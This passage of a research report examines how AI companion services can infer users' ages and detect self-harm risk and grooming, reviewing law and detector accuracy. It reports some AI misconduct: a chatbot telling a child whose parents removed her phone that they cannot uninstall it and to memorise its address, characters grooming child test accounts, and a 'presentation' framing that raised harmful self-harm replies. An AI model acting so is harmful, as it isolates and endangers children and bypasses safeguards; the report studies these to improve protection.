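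The company could also delete the signals after each prediction and keep only the result, "adult" or "minor". This limits what a thief could steal and what the company could reuse. *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, warns that smaller AI companies may be tempted to use age-check data for advertising. Deletion is therefore worthwhile, but it happens only after the company has profiled the user.

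It also achieves little if the company keeps the chats themselves, because anyone who buys them could predict the users' ages again, along with much else. Character.AI is now bankrupt, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports a $10 million offer for its platform and nearly all its consumer data, including the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts. That is less than 50 cents per account. Forty-two attorneys general have objected, and the court has ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale. Smalley's *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026) cites a Justice Department filing in which the chatbot tells a user that their conversations are confidential.

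A narrower method is to act only when a user states her age. A classifier could look for messages such as "I'm 13" without keeping any history or building a profile of adults. It would probably have caught the testers who told ChatGPT they were 13. But it would miss every child who never mentions her age, and it could misread an adult who is writing a story or quoting her daughter, so the service could ask the user to confirm before changing anything.

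American law gives companies a reason to avoid noticing when a child states their age, because the statement could give a general-audience service the actual knowledge that makes COPPA apply.

### What Indian and European law allow

India's exemption for confirming that a user is not a child appears to cover age inference, even when it involves monitoring over time. But a company may process data only as far as the confirmation requires. Once it has confirmed that a user is an adult, it has no reason to keep predicting her age. If the system concludes that a user is probably a child, the company needs a parent's consent to go on processing her data, and it can't rely on this exemption to keep predicting her age until she turns 18.

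Scores in the middle are harder to act on. A 70% chance that someone is an adult hardly confirms it, and collecting more chats until the score rises could turn a brief check into months of monitoring. A company would be safer limiting how long the check can run, then asking for stronger proof of age.

The GDPR's data minimisation principle, set out in Article 5, requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. A company should therefore start with the least revealing signals, such as the age of the account, and analyse the topics of a user's chats only if those signals leave real doubt about the user's age. Topics are the most intrusive signal because a question about puberty or contraception may reveal something about the user's health as well as their age.

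The company must also show why a less intrusive method wouldn't work. If adults can easily prove that they are over 18 without revealing anything else, analysing everyone's chats for weeks is hard to justify. The company could argue that proof at sign-up doesn't show who uses the account later, but that is a better argument for checking accounts that show signs of use by a child than for scoring everyone continuously. The Digital Services Act also doesn't require a company to profile everyone to find minors.

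### Child settings for everyone

A company can avoid the circularity completely only if it stops predicting age. It can instead give every user the child settings and let adults prove their age if they want more. The Meta settlement does something similar for new users, who get the teen settings if Meta hasn't assessed their age within 14 days. EPIC, an American privacy group, proposes a related default for social media that would limit how platforms use people's data to choose what to show them. Adults could opt in to more.

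This replaces profiling with more age checks. If 20% of the adults in the illustrative service wanted the adult version, 180,000 people would have to prove their age, compared with at most 45,000 under inference. That tradeoff is good if they can use a cryptographic proof, but much worse if they have to upload passports to a company that keeps them.

The number of age checks also depends on how strict the child settings are. If the settings block little more than sexual roleplay, many adults may never change them. If they include California's two-hour daily limit, most heavy users will want to turn them off. Milder settings reduce the number of checks but protect children less.

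A child can still use an adult's proof of age, and a company that doesn't infer age from chats is less likely to notice. Checking chats for explicit statements of age would catch some of these children without profiling everyone else.

In India, a company that takes this approach will still need to know which users are children, because it will need a parent's consent for each child, however safe its settings are.

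## How well can self-harm risk be detected in a conversation?

Even when a service knows a user is 15, it has to judge from what she writes whether she is in danger. In tests, the best current detectors catch most plain statements of suicidal intent but do much worse with hints. Because suicidal conversations are such a small share of the total, even a good detector will mostly flag people who are not suicidal. Letting the detector use earlier conversations seems to help, though no published test appears to measure by how much for teenagers who use AI companions.

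### Keywords, classifiers and language models

The simplest detector shows a helpline number when a message contains a listed word or phrase, such as "suicide" or "kill myself". Keyword rules are cheap, fast and easy to inspect, but they don't take meaning into account. They would flag a pupil writing an essay on *Romeo and Juliet* and miss a girl who asks who would look after her dog if she weren't around.

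A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. Many classifiers first turn each message into a set of numbers called an embedding. Messages with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so the classifier can recognise "I can't do this anymore" as a possible sign of risk even if nobody put that phrase on a keyword list.

The third method is to give a language model a written description of each level of risk and ask which one fits. The model can take into account whether a remark is a joke, a quotation or a worry about somebody else, but it costs more to run. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, paid $1.05 per thousand posts for the most accurate model they tested. If a service had a million users who each sent 50 messages a week, grading every message at that price would cost about $52,500 a week.

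A system can use less computing by running a classifier on everything and a language model only on what the classifier flags. Ash, a mental health chatbot, works this way. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), some of whose authors work for Ash's maker, describes a classifier that flags anything possibly related to self-harm and a slower language model that filters out false alarms. If the language model confirms a suicide risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns.

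### What the grades mean

Clinicians often assess suicide risk with the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale. Its questions progress from a wish to be dead, through thoughts of killing oneself, to a method, an intention to act and a worked-out plan. Other questions cover past behaviour. Krishnan and colleagues adapted it into a simpler, four-level scale for grading single posts. The first three columns of the table follow their scale, and the last is only an illustration of what a companion service might do.

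| Grade | What the post shows | What a clinician would do | What a companion could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Suicide comes up, but with no sign of personal risk, as when a girl worries about a friend | Make sure help is available | Show a helpline number |
| Ideation | Hopelessness or a wish not to exist, with no plan | Talk about it directly, plan for safety, follow up | Ask about her safety and refer her |
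| Behaviour | Thoughts of a method, access to means, growing urgency | Assess her promptly, limit access to means | Connect her to a crisis line; ask a person to review the chat |
| Attempt | A recent or imminent attempt, or a goodbye | Treat it as an emergency | Direct her to emergency services; review at once |

A detector that returns only "risk" or "no risk" can't support different responses to the cases in the last three rows, so the service would either overreact to sad remarks or underreact to emergencies.

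Krishnan and colleagues tested how well software could reproduce these grades, using 516 posts from a Reddit forum for suicidal people that a psychiatrist had graded. OpenAI's moderation tool, which developers use to find content that breaks platform rules, was good at separating the two lower grades from the two higher ones. But it often graded posts too high, putting 69 of the 123 "behaviour" posts and 21 of the 54 "ideation" posts in the top grade. Language models given a clinical description of each grade did better. The best had an average F1 score of 0.56 across the four grades, compared with 0.40 for the moderation tool. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms.) Some of that advantage may arise because the psychiatrist who graded the posts also wrote the descriptions.

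Every method did worst on "ideation", with an F1 score no higher than about 0.32, yet the state chatbot laws require companies to make a referral as soon as a user expresses suicidal ideation. Krishnan and colleagues point out that California's SB 243 also requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". A moderation score that confuses a wish not to exist with an attempt would be a weak candidate for such a method.

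A classifier can only assess what a child has already written, but the chatbot can ask follow-up questions, as someone using the Columbia scale can. If a girl's message could mean either exhaustion or a wish to die, the service may learn more by asking her directly than by using a better classifier.

### From a grade to a response

Sword Health, a digital health company, has built a system in which the grade changes what the chatbot says. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, describe three steps:

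1. A small classifier reads each new message together with the earlier turns of the conversation and labels it safe, self-harm or harm to others.
2. A reasoning model checks the flagged messages and removes false alarms such as metaphors or accounts of past events.
3. If it confirms the risk, the system gives the chatbot a crisis protocol to follow in its reply.

Psychologists rated simulated conversations with and without the safety system, unaware that the conversations differed in this way. With the system, the estimated chance of a suitable crisis response rose from 63% to 89% for one chatbot and from 28% to 88% for another. The second chatbot did much worse without the system, so some products may need more work on their responses than on detection.

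General chatbots use similar steps. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI had begun sending conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* adds that ChatGPT refuses requests for self-harm instructions and shows local crisis resources. Adults can also name a person for OpenAI to notify. A small trained team reviews the situation before OpenAI sends a notice, which contains no chat details.

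*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 scripted conversations, with opening messages based on levels of the Columbia scale. The chatbots referred the user to outside help in their first reply 99.7% of the time. The scripted user then refused up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 usually stopped suggesting outside help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always continued through the tenth. In all five product lines where the researchers could compare two versions, the newer one stopped sooner.

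Repeating a helpline number ten times may not be the right response. Only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked what was stopping the user from seeking it. A teenager may be avoiding the call because her mother would see it on the phone bill, and a chatbot that asked could suggest another way to get help.

### Plain statements and hints

The highest accuracy figures come from tests on short, explicit messages. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested a filter built by Verily, a health technology company, on 1,800 simulated messages, half of them about a crisis. The filter caught 99% of the crisis messages and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the others. But about 91% of the crisis messages were explicit, and the non-crisis messages were about things like appointments and insurance bills, which are easy to tell apart from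 a suicidal remark.

On a second set of messages, written by people, the filter still caught 98% of the unsafe ones but wrongly flagged 14% of the safe ones. All the safe messages in that set related to mental health, so they were closer to what a sad but not suicidal teenager might write to a companion.

The table shows sensitivity (the share of real cases that a detector catches) and specificity (the share of harmless cases that it doesn't flag). The tests differ in difficulty, so the rows aren't a ranking.

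| Detector and source | Test material | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verily's filter (Nelson and colleagues) | 1,800 simulated messages, eight kinds of crisis | 99% | 99.2% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool (Nelson and colleagues) | The same messages | 42% | 99.9% |
| Verily's filter (Nelson and colleagues) | 794 messages written by people | 98% | 86% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool (Nelson and colleagues) | The same 794 messages | 88% | 90% |
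| Sword Health's system (Areias and colleagues) | 400 simulated conversations, harm to self or others | 92% | 85% |
| Language-model judge (Stamatis and colleagues) | 600 real conversations with Ash | 100% (6 of 6) | 99.2% |

The moderation tool scored only 42%, but the test included neglect, psychosis and other dangers that its makers did not design it to find. The Ash judge's perfect score comes from only six cases, so its true sensitivity could be as low as 54%.

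That judge was an auditing tool, and the classifier that protects Ash's users did less well. In a larger sample of 20,000 conversations, the classifier missed 80 that clinicians confirmed were about suicide or self-harm. It had also flagged 456 that the judge considered risky, but clinicians didn't check those. If all 456 were real cases, the classifier caught 85% of the cases that the audit found, and if some weren't, it caught a smaller share. The chatbot gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 missed conversations, which is a good reason to have two independent safeguards.

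One of Ash's users invented a code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in this code, the classifier did not flag the messages, but the chatbot interpreted the code correctly and offered help. A keyword list could not detect a private code like this. Shared slang such as "unalive" is easier to detect because a company can add it to its training examples, but the company has to update them as slang changes.

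Role-play is harder to judge because the words may belong to a character. A boy who writes a death scene with his companion may be enjoying a story, or the story may be the only way he can bring himself to talk about suicide. The tests in the table don't separately measure how well detectors can tell these apart. In a related test of chatbots' replies, not of detection, Stamatis and colleagues added "This is for a presentation" to requests for harmful information about suicide and self-harm. Kimi K2's share of harmful replies rose from 13% to 58%, while GPT-5's hardly changed.

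It can also be hard to tell when a crisis happened, because "I tried to kill myself" may describe last night or three years ago. *CRADLE BENCH* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) provides a test set that covers seven kinds of crisis and records when each one happened, so researchers can check whether a detector distinguishes recent crises from older ones.

The tests by Nelson, Krishnan and Nepal and their colleagues were all in English, so accuracy in other languages is mostly unknown. Nelson and colleagues expect language models to work reasonably well in other languages, but a company serving Indian teenagers who mix Hindi and English in one sentence can't assume it will get the same accuracy as in the English tests.

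### Tests with simulated teenagers

The most detailed test for this age group is *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers worked with 12 clinicians to write 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17, then expanded them into 983 versions. A language model played the teenager in up to 20 exchanges with each of 18 chatbots. The teenager spoke openly in some versions and in others hinted, denied the problem, refused help or argued with the chatbot. The researchers ran the conversations with and without an instruction telling the chatbot that the user was a teenager and to put the user's safety first.

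That instruction cut the overall failure rate from 43% to 25%. Failures to discourage emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%. The failure rate for indirect signs of suicide risk was 52% with or without it, and about three-quarters of self-harm cases still ended in failure.

The scoring behind these rates was strict, because a chatbot that failed any version of a scenario counted as failing the whole scenario. A language model did the marking, though it mostly agreed with clinicians. Even so, the results matter for the age checks that new laws require, because telling a chatbot that its user was a child made it more careful about romance and dependence but no better at noticing indirect signs that she might be suicidal.

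Some of the chatbots saved the reasoning they produced before replying, and this reasoning helps explain the failures. When a teenager's opening message contained a warning sign, the reasoning identified it as a safety concern in 69% of cases. In nearly all the others, it mentioned the detail without connecting it to any risk. When the reasoning identified a risk but didn't plan everything the situation required, 58% of replies still failed, compared with 66% when it missed the risk altogether.

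Results from simulated teenagers may not carry over to real ones. Clinicians found the simulated messages realistic, but the researchers didn't ask any adolescents. *Keyphrase Generative Representation of Youth Crisis Conversations Beyond Static Taxonomies* (2026) analyses 703,975 real text conversations with Kids Help Phone, a Canadian support service, and relies on labels that trained responders assigned after each one. But those users had chosen to contact a support line and were talking to a person, so they may have been more direct than a child who starts talking about self-harm partway through a chat with an AI companion.

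### Why most flags are wrong

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent" in their conversations. This leaves out users who only hint at it. Krishnan and colleagues cite a corresponding figure of more than 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It warns that its estimates could change materially, because small differences in measurement matter a lot when something is so rare. OpenAI's later account of its safety work, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), gives no newer rate.

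If 1,500 of a service's one million weekly users are at risk of self-harm, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would correctly flag 1,350 of them and wrongly flag 9,985 other users. Only about one flag in eight would be right.

| Share of users with explicit signs | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases found | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 90% | 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
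| 0.15% | 99% | 99% | 1,485 | 9,985 | 13% |
| 0.15% | 90% | 99.9% | 1,350 | about 1,000 | 57% |
| 1% | 90% | 99% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |

Better specificity greatly increases the share of flags that are correct, while better sensitivity finds another 135 people but barely changes that share. The last row resembles what Stamatis and colleagues found on Ash, where 1% of a random sample of conversations concerned suicide or self-harm and six of the judge's 11 flags were correct.

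The calculation treats 99% as the specificity for a whole week of use. If the service instead checks each message separately, a user who sends 50 harmless messages a week, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, has a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of at least one. To keep her weekly chance at 1%, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one message in 5,000. In practice the errors wouldn't be independent, since someone who writes gloomy song lyrics may set off the classifier repeatedly and most people never will. But a company that advertises "99% accuracy" per message could still be flagging a large share of its users.

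More careful checking can remove some false alarms. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a system that varies how many model judgements it collects for each case instead of using a fixed number. In one test, this cut false alarms by 40% and left the number of misses unchanged. Models also differ in how readily they flag a crisis. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), three models assessed the same 3,000 items, and one flagged 16% while another flagged 11%.

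Human review is only practical if the flags are reasonably selective. Stamatis and colleagues ran their judge four times on each conversation. At first, they sent clinicians every conversation that the judge had flagged at least once and the app's own classifier hadn't flagged. Clinicians found no suicide or self-harm risk in 231 of those 276 conversations. They couldn't keep up with the volume, so the team required three flags out of four for the next batch. About half of the conversations they reviewed from that batch were real cases.

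None of these rates can safely be applied to minors. OpenAI's 0.15% is for ChatGPT users in general, including people who use it only for practical tasks, and there is no separate figure for teenagers. The rate could be higher on a companion that children use for comfort, especially since most mental health problems emerge in adolescence, as Mock and colleagues note. A higher rate would mean that a larger share of flags were correct. But sensitivity could be lower, because teenagers often fear that a professional they confide in will call their parents, and a child with the same fear about a chatbot may only hint at the problem. Specificity could also be lower if a detector takes teenage exaggeration literally.

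### How much history adds

If detection fails mainly on hints of self-harm risk, reading more of a child's conversations should help. The evidence mostly supports this, but much of it comes from Reddit, and it rarely measures what a companion service would need to know.

Areias and colleagues' system caught 92% of risky conversations but only 57% of the individual messages that psychologists had marked as risky. This gap is not good evidence that looking at whole conversations helps, because the system read the earlier turns in both cases. The rate for conversations is higher mainly because a single flag anywhere in a risky conversation counts as a success. A single false flag also makes a safe conversation count as a false alarm, so specificity fell from 96% for messages to 85% for conversations.

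The lower figure partly reflects psychologists' disagreement about when risk begins. When more than one saw risk in a conversation, they chose the same starting message only 61% of the time. But in about a fifth of risky conversations, the system first flagged risk at least two turns after the psychologists did.

Detection may also be less reliable in long conversations. Areias and colleagues found no drop in accuracy as conversations got longer, but only 47 of their conversations had 19 or more turns. OpenAI reports over 95% reliability in difficult long conversations after its 2025 update, but this measures whether ChatGPT replied as intended, not whether it detected risk. Mock and colleagues cite research in which detection of suicidal thoughts got worse as a conversation went on. A teenager's three-hour conversation with a companion can easily be longer than any in these tests.

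The closest thing to a test of how well a real chatbot detects risk over time comes from OpenAI. In May 2026, the company described "safety summaries", short factual notes that a model writes about earlier signs of danger. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. OpenAI says that in difficult test cases about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate conversations.

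These are large gains, but they measure replies rather than detection. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 39% improvement could mean a rise from 30% to 42% or from 70% to 97%. At the same time, it trained the model to use context more carefully, so the gains can't all be attributed to the summaries. The company chose cases in which history mattered, so the results don't show how often it matters in ordinary use.

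A summary also helps only if the first hint is strong enough to record. A system that writes notes only about clear danger may have nothing on file about the girl who isn't sleeping and has left the football team when she asks about her dog. To detect her risk, it would have to make notes about many children who are merely tired.

*Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals* (Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) compared 500 Reddit users who eventually posted in a forum for suicidal people with 500 who had never posted about mental health. Psychologists read the earlier posts of 150 people in the first group and found no explicit suicidal content in 87% of cases. A model given each person's earlier posts and posts by others around them still sorted people into the right group about 95% of the time.

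That suggests ordinary posts contain warning signs, but the test was easier than detection in real life because half of the people in it went on to post in the forum, and the comparison group excluded anyone who had ever joined a mental health discussion. If only 0.15% of users were at risk, a detector that correctly classified 95% of both at-risk users and everyone else would raise about 35 false alarms for every correct flag. The model also used posts by other people, which a private conversation with a companion doesn't include.

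*Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (2026) measures the value of a user's history more directly. Its model predicted which users would post to seek help and how soon. Accuracy was measured with the C-index, the share of pairs of users that a model puts in the right order, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Reading each user's full history instead of only their ten latest posts raised the model's score from 0.677 to 0.763, a useful but modest gain.

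In *Suicidal Comment Tree Dataset* (2025), adding a user's earlier posts and discussions raised the assessed risk in 112 cases in one comparison and 171 in another, and never lowered it. The paper presents this as evidence that single posts lead to underestimates. That may be right, but a longer record also contains more bad days, so a system that only ever raises its risk estimate in response to history would produce more false alarms as well as fewer misses. A service should therefore test whether a reassuring history ever lowers its detector's scores.

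The best-known research competition on early detection is eRisk, which releases people's writings in order and rewards systems for recognising a problem correctly and early. It has run tasks on self-harm, but recent ones focus on other conditions. *SINAI at eRisk@CLEF 2025* (2025) describes a task in which systems read full conversations in sequence to find early signs of depression, and the title of the 2026 overview mentions depression and ADHD. eRisk is a good model for testing companions because it penalises delay, but its depression scores don't measure how quickly a company would notice a suicidal child.

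A chatbot that remembers a user's crisis may still respond badly afterwards. Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, simulated 60 sessions between a chatbot with memory and users based on 22 adults' donated chat histories, with a crisis halfway through. After the crisis, the chatbot often gave advice before the user was ready and frequently left out things clinicians expected, such as following up or planning next steps. A longer record can help a service respond better, but the service still has to design how the chatbot uses it.

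No published study seems to have run the same detector on single messages, whole sessions and several weeks of sessions from the same teenagers' conversations with a companion. Such a study could measure how many more children the detector finds when it has more text, how many more false alarms it raises and how many days earlier it detects the risk. Until one does, a company's claim that it needs three weeks of a child's chats to keep her safe is plausible but untested.

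### Detecting distress is easier than predicting an attempt

All these tests measure how well software matches people's judgments of what a text expresses, or how well it predicts who will later post in a certain forum. None of them tracked whether users attempted suicide. Krishnan and colleagues state that their grades describe posts and do not show what happened to the people who wrote them.

Predicting a suicide attempt is much harder. Nelson and colleagues cite research finding that clinicians are only slightly better than chance at recognising who is in crisis, even though they can meet the person and ask questions. Krishnan and colleagues note that established clinical risk tools also produce many false positives. Risk can change within hours, after a breakup or a night of drinking. Shimgekar and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that only about 46% of people who have suicidal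 thoughts disclose them.

A high score from a detector can give a service a good reason to ask a girl whether she is safe, but a much weaker reason to tell anyone that she is likely to attempt suicide. A low score is equally limited as evidence that she is safe, because she may have decided not to tell the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts.

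## How can grooming by people or by the chatbot itself be detected?

In grooming, unlike self-harm, the danger comes from someone or something other than the child. The source may be an adult who reaches the child through a platform's messages or through a character he has published there. It may also be the chatbot, whose replies can become sexual, romantic, secretive or isolating with no adult involved. A service usually has to follow a long exchange between two people to detect an adult groomer, but it can control the chatbot by checking each reply before the child sees it. Checking replies requires much less information about the child, though it still requires some.

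### The stages of grooming

Many detectors build on a five-stage model of grooming that Rachel O'Connell, a British researcher, published in 2003 after posing as a child in chat rooms. The first two columns of the table follow her stages. The others give examples of signals a classifier might use and innocent talk it might wrongly flag as grooming.

| Stage | What the adult does | Possible signs | Innocent lookalike |
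|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship | Gets to know the child | Questions about age, school and location | Two children who have just met in a game |
| Relationship | Becomes someone to confide in | Compliments, sympathy about parents | A kind older cousin |
| Risk assessment | Finds out who might notice | Questions about who checks the phone | A teenager who wants privacy |
| Exclusivity | Makes the bond special and secret | "Don't tell anyone", talk of trust | Best friends |
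| Sexual | Asks for sexual talk, photos or a meeting | Explicit words, requests for images | Two 16-year-olds flirting |

Groomers skip stages, repeat them and go back to earlier ones, and much of their talk isn't sexual. Gupta, Kumaraguru and Sureka (2012) labelled 75 grooming chats by stage and found that relationship-forming was more prominent than the sexual stage. A filter for explicit words would therefore react late, perhaps after the child has sent a photo.

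Each sign is weak by itself, so a detector has to combine them across many messages. A typical one works like this:

1. The service puts the messages between two accounts in order.
2. A classifier scores a window of the latest messages, and the window moves forward as new ones arrive.
3. The system raises an alarm only when several recent windows look suspicious, so that one odd remark doesn't trigger it. Vogt, Leser and Akbik (2021) tested a detector of this kind.
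4. A reviewer reads the exchange and decides whether to block the adult or report him.

This longitudinal detection creates a record that involves the child, but the service can build most of that record around the adult. A man who writes to forty children he doesn't know in one week is suspicious whatever he says, and the service can detect this from who contacts whom, without reading any messages. This approach is easier to reconcile with India's ban, which covers only the monitoring of children, although a groomer who registers as a 14-year-old would look like a child to the service.

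An adult could also reach children by publishing a character that asks for their usernames on another app, or by pretending to be a character himself. AI Accountability Lab's *AI Companions* (2026), a study of five companion apps by researchers at Trinity College Dublin, found that one of them, Linky, didn't distinguish messages sent by people from messages sent by AI characters. A child using such an app might not realise that an adult was writing to them. Clearly labelling which messages come from people would help. A service can also check a character's written instructions for attempts to collect contact details, which doesn't require any child's data.

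### The 2012 competition and its decoys

The best-known public test of grooming detectors is a 2012 competition run by PAN, a series of contests in text analysis. Teams had to find 254 groomers among roughly 219,000 chat users. The winning team, led by Esaú Villatoro-Tello, used one classifier to pick out suspicious conversations and another to tell the groomer from the victim. It flagged 204 people, 200 of them correctly, and missed 54 groomers.

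The test produced only four false alarms among so many users, but its data made the task easier than real detection. The grooming chats came from Perverted-Justice, an American group whose adult volunteers posed as children to expose offenders, while the ordinary chats came from other websites. A classifier could have scored well partly by learning to recognise which website a chat came from.

The "children" in the grooming chats were also adults. A volunteer who wants evidence has a reason to keep the conversation going, whereas a real child may change the subject, refuse or stop replying. *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification* (2025) notes that detectors still rely mainly on decoy chats, although linguists dispute how realistic those chats are. It also found that the models performed differently on chats with decoys, police officers and real victims because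 the share of coded language varied between them.

Bihani, Ringenberg and Rayz (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory*, measured what a detector misses. They used chats in which people had marked twelve grooming strategies, such as compliments, secrecy, requests for images and checking the child's willingness. Each strategy scored 0, 0.5 or 1, and the total was the risk score. They trained a small language model to predict this score from three consecutive messages, with a separate version for each of three kinds of chat.

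| Average squared error | Real victims | Decoys | Police officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate risk | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Severe risk | 9.1 | 7.8 | 6.6 |
| All chats | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

An error of 9.1 means the prediction was typically off by about three strategies. The model did worst on severe risk, especially when the victim was real, though its overall error was about the same for all three groups. Many of the severe messages it misjudged were indirect and contained no explicit language. Bihani and colleagues trained and tested each version on the same kind of chat, so their results don't show how well a detector trained on chats with decoys would work with real children, which is what a company most needs to know.

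Larger language models may understand hints better, but they still have to be tested on real conversations, which young people can donate. *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025) used a large language model to look for harassment in 80,053 Instagram messages that 26 adolescents had donated. A similar collection of grooming conversations would be much harder to assemble, since few volunteers would have been groomed and those who had might not want to share the messages.

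### The EU's exception for scanning messages

The EU's ePrivacy Directive requires private messages to be kept confidential. Since December 2020, it has covered messaging apps and webmail as well as telephone companies, so a company that scans messages for grooming needs an exception. The EU passed a temporary exception in 2021 and let it lapse on 3 April 2026, after its institutions failed to agree on an extension. The Council of the EU's *Outcome of the written procedure initiated by CM 3755/26* (2026) records the approval of a replacement on 23 July. The replacement runs until 3 April 2028, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community.

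The new exception lets companies scan but doesn't oblige them to. The text, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), sets these conditions for detecting the "solicitation of children":

- The software may use only relevant key indicators and objective risk factors, such as an age difference and the likely involvement of a child.
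- It may detect patterns that point to abuse but must not be able to deduce what the conversation is about.
- A person must confirm the suspicion before the company reports anyone.
- The company may keep the data for no more than 12 months after identifying suspected abuse, and must publish its error rates.
- It may not scan audio or end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read.

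Two of these conditions cause problems in practice. To use an age difference as a risk factor, a company needs at least rough data on both people's ages. A large language model detects indirect grooming by working out what a conversation means, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that the software must not deduce the conversation's substance. The exception lifts only the confidentiality rule, so the company still needs a legal ground under the GDPR.

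The permanent law, which the Commission proposed in May 2022, is overdue. Negotiators are due to finish on 8 December 2026, but Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reported six days before that date that they still disagreed on important points. Parliament wants companies to scan only specific targets, and only with a judge's approval, but the Council and the Commission disagree, according to Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*. As of late November, it was also undecided whether permanent voluntary scanning would cover grooming.

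A child's conversation with a chatbot probably falls outside these rules. The exception covers "interpersonal" services, which EU telecoms law defines as allowing an exchange between a finite number of persons, and a chatbot isn't a person. A company would therefore not need the exception to scan a child's chats with a companion, but it also would not have to follow the exception's safeguards, such as human confirmation before a report. Only the GDPR and other general laws would apply. Within one app, a girl's message to a school friend could have stronger protection from scanning than her message to My AI, even if the message to My AI is far more private.

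### When the child mentions the groomer

Many groomers never use the companion platform. For example, a man might befriend a boy in a game and ask him for photos, and the companion company would learn about the man only if the boy mentioned him to the chatbot. A classifier cannot look for stages of grooming in messages the company never receives, so the company has to recognise grooming from the boy's own account.

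Published safety categories mostly don't cover the grooming of users. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, examined 17 sets of categories from safety classifiers, benchmarks and company policies. Of the 144 definitions they could classify, 104 described the chatbot's output, 25 the user's intentions and 15 the user's own situation. None described a user being harmed by another person. Child abuse appeared often, but as something the chatbot must not write or help with. Companies may have unpublished categories that cover grooming better.

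The researchers also sent five messages from imaginary children to six general chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini. When a child reported that a friend was being abused and asked how to keep it secret, all six recognised the harm. They did much worse when a child mentioned her own situation in passing, for example while asking for help with homework. None of the 30 replies contained an open question of the kind child interviewers recommend, such as "What happened?" The test was small, but its results resemble those for self-harm, where chatbots also handled plain statements better than hints.

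Better detection would produce the same large number of false alarms, because children often complain about adults. It is also harder to design a useful response to disclosures of abuse than to suicidal talk. Egal and Taskin point out that classifiers usually block or refuse whatever they flag, which is the worst way to treat a child who has just disclosed abuse. Alerting a parent is no safer if the parent is the abuser.

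### Checking the chatbot's replies

When the chatbot itself is the danger, the company controls the whole source of it. It can use four kinds of check:

| Check | What it examines | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Example conversations, before release | Ordinary sexual and romantic replies | Unusual role-play, very long chats |
| Reply filter | Each draft reply | Explicit content | Manipulation in mild words |
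| Character review | A character's name, picture, description and opening line | Characters designed for sex or abuse | What a harmless-looking character says later |
| Simulated child accounts | Whole conversations with testers posing as children | Problems that build up gradually | Anything the testers don't try |

When the reply filter scores a draft too high, the service discards the draft and either has the model generate another or shows a standard message. How well this protects a child depends on the filter's categories. Meta defines sexual content for Llama Guard, its free safety classifier, as "Responses that contain erotica". That definition would cover an explicit scene but not replies that draw a child away from her family.

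In *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a simulated child wrote that her parents had discovered her Replika friend and taken her phone away for good. The model Kimi K2 replied that "they can't uninstall me from any device you can access", told her to memorise its web address and promised to be waiting. An adult who wrote this to a child would be grooming her, even though nothing in it is sexual. A filter therefore needs separate categories for secrecy, exclusivity and hostility to parents, and the stages of human grooming are a reasonable list to start from.

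### What audits have found

Simulated child accounts provide the most direct evidence about sexual content. In September 2025, two American campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, published a test in which adults used accounts registered to children to talk to Character.AI's characters for 50 hours. They counted 669 harmful interactions, of which 296, about six an hour, involved grooming or sexual exploitation. Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chats for minors the following month.

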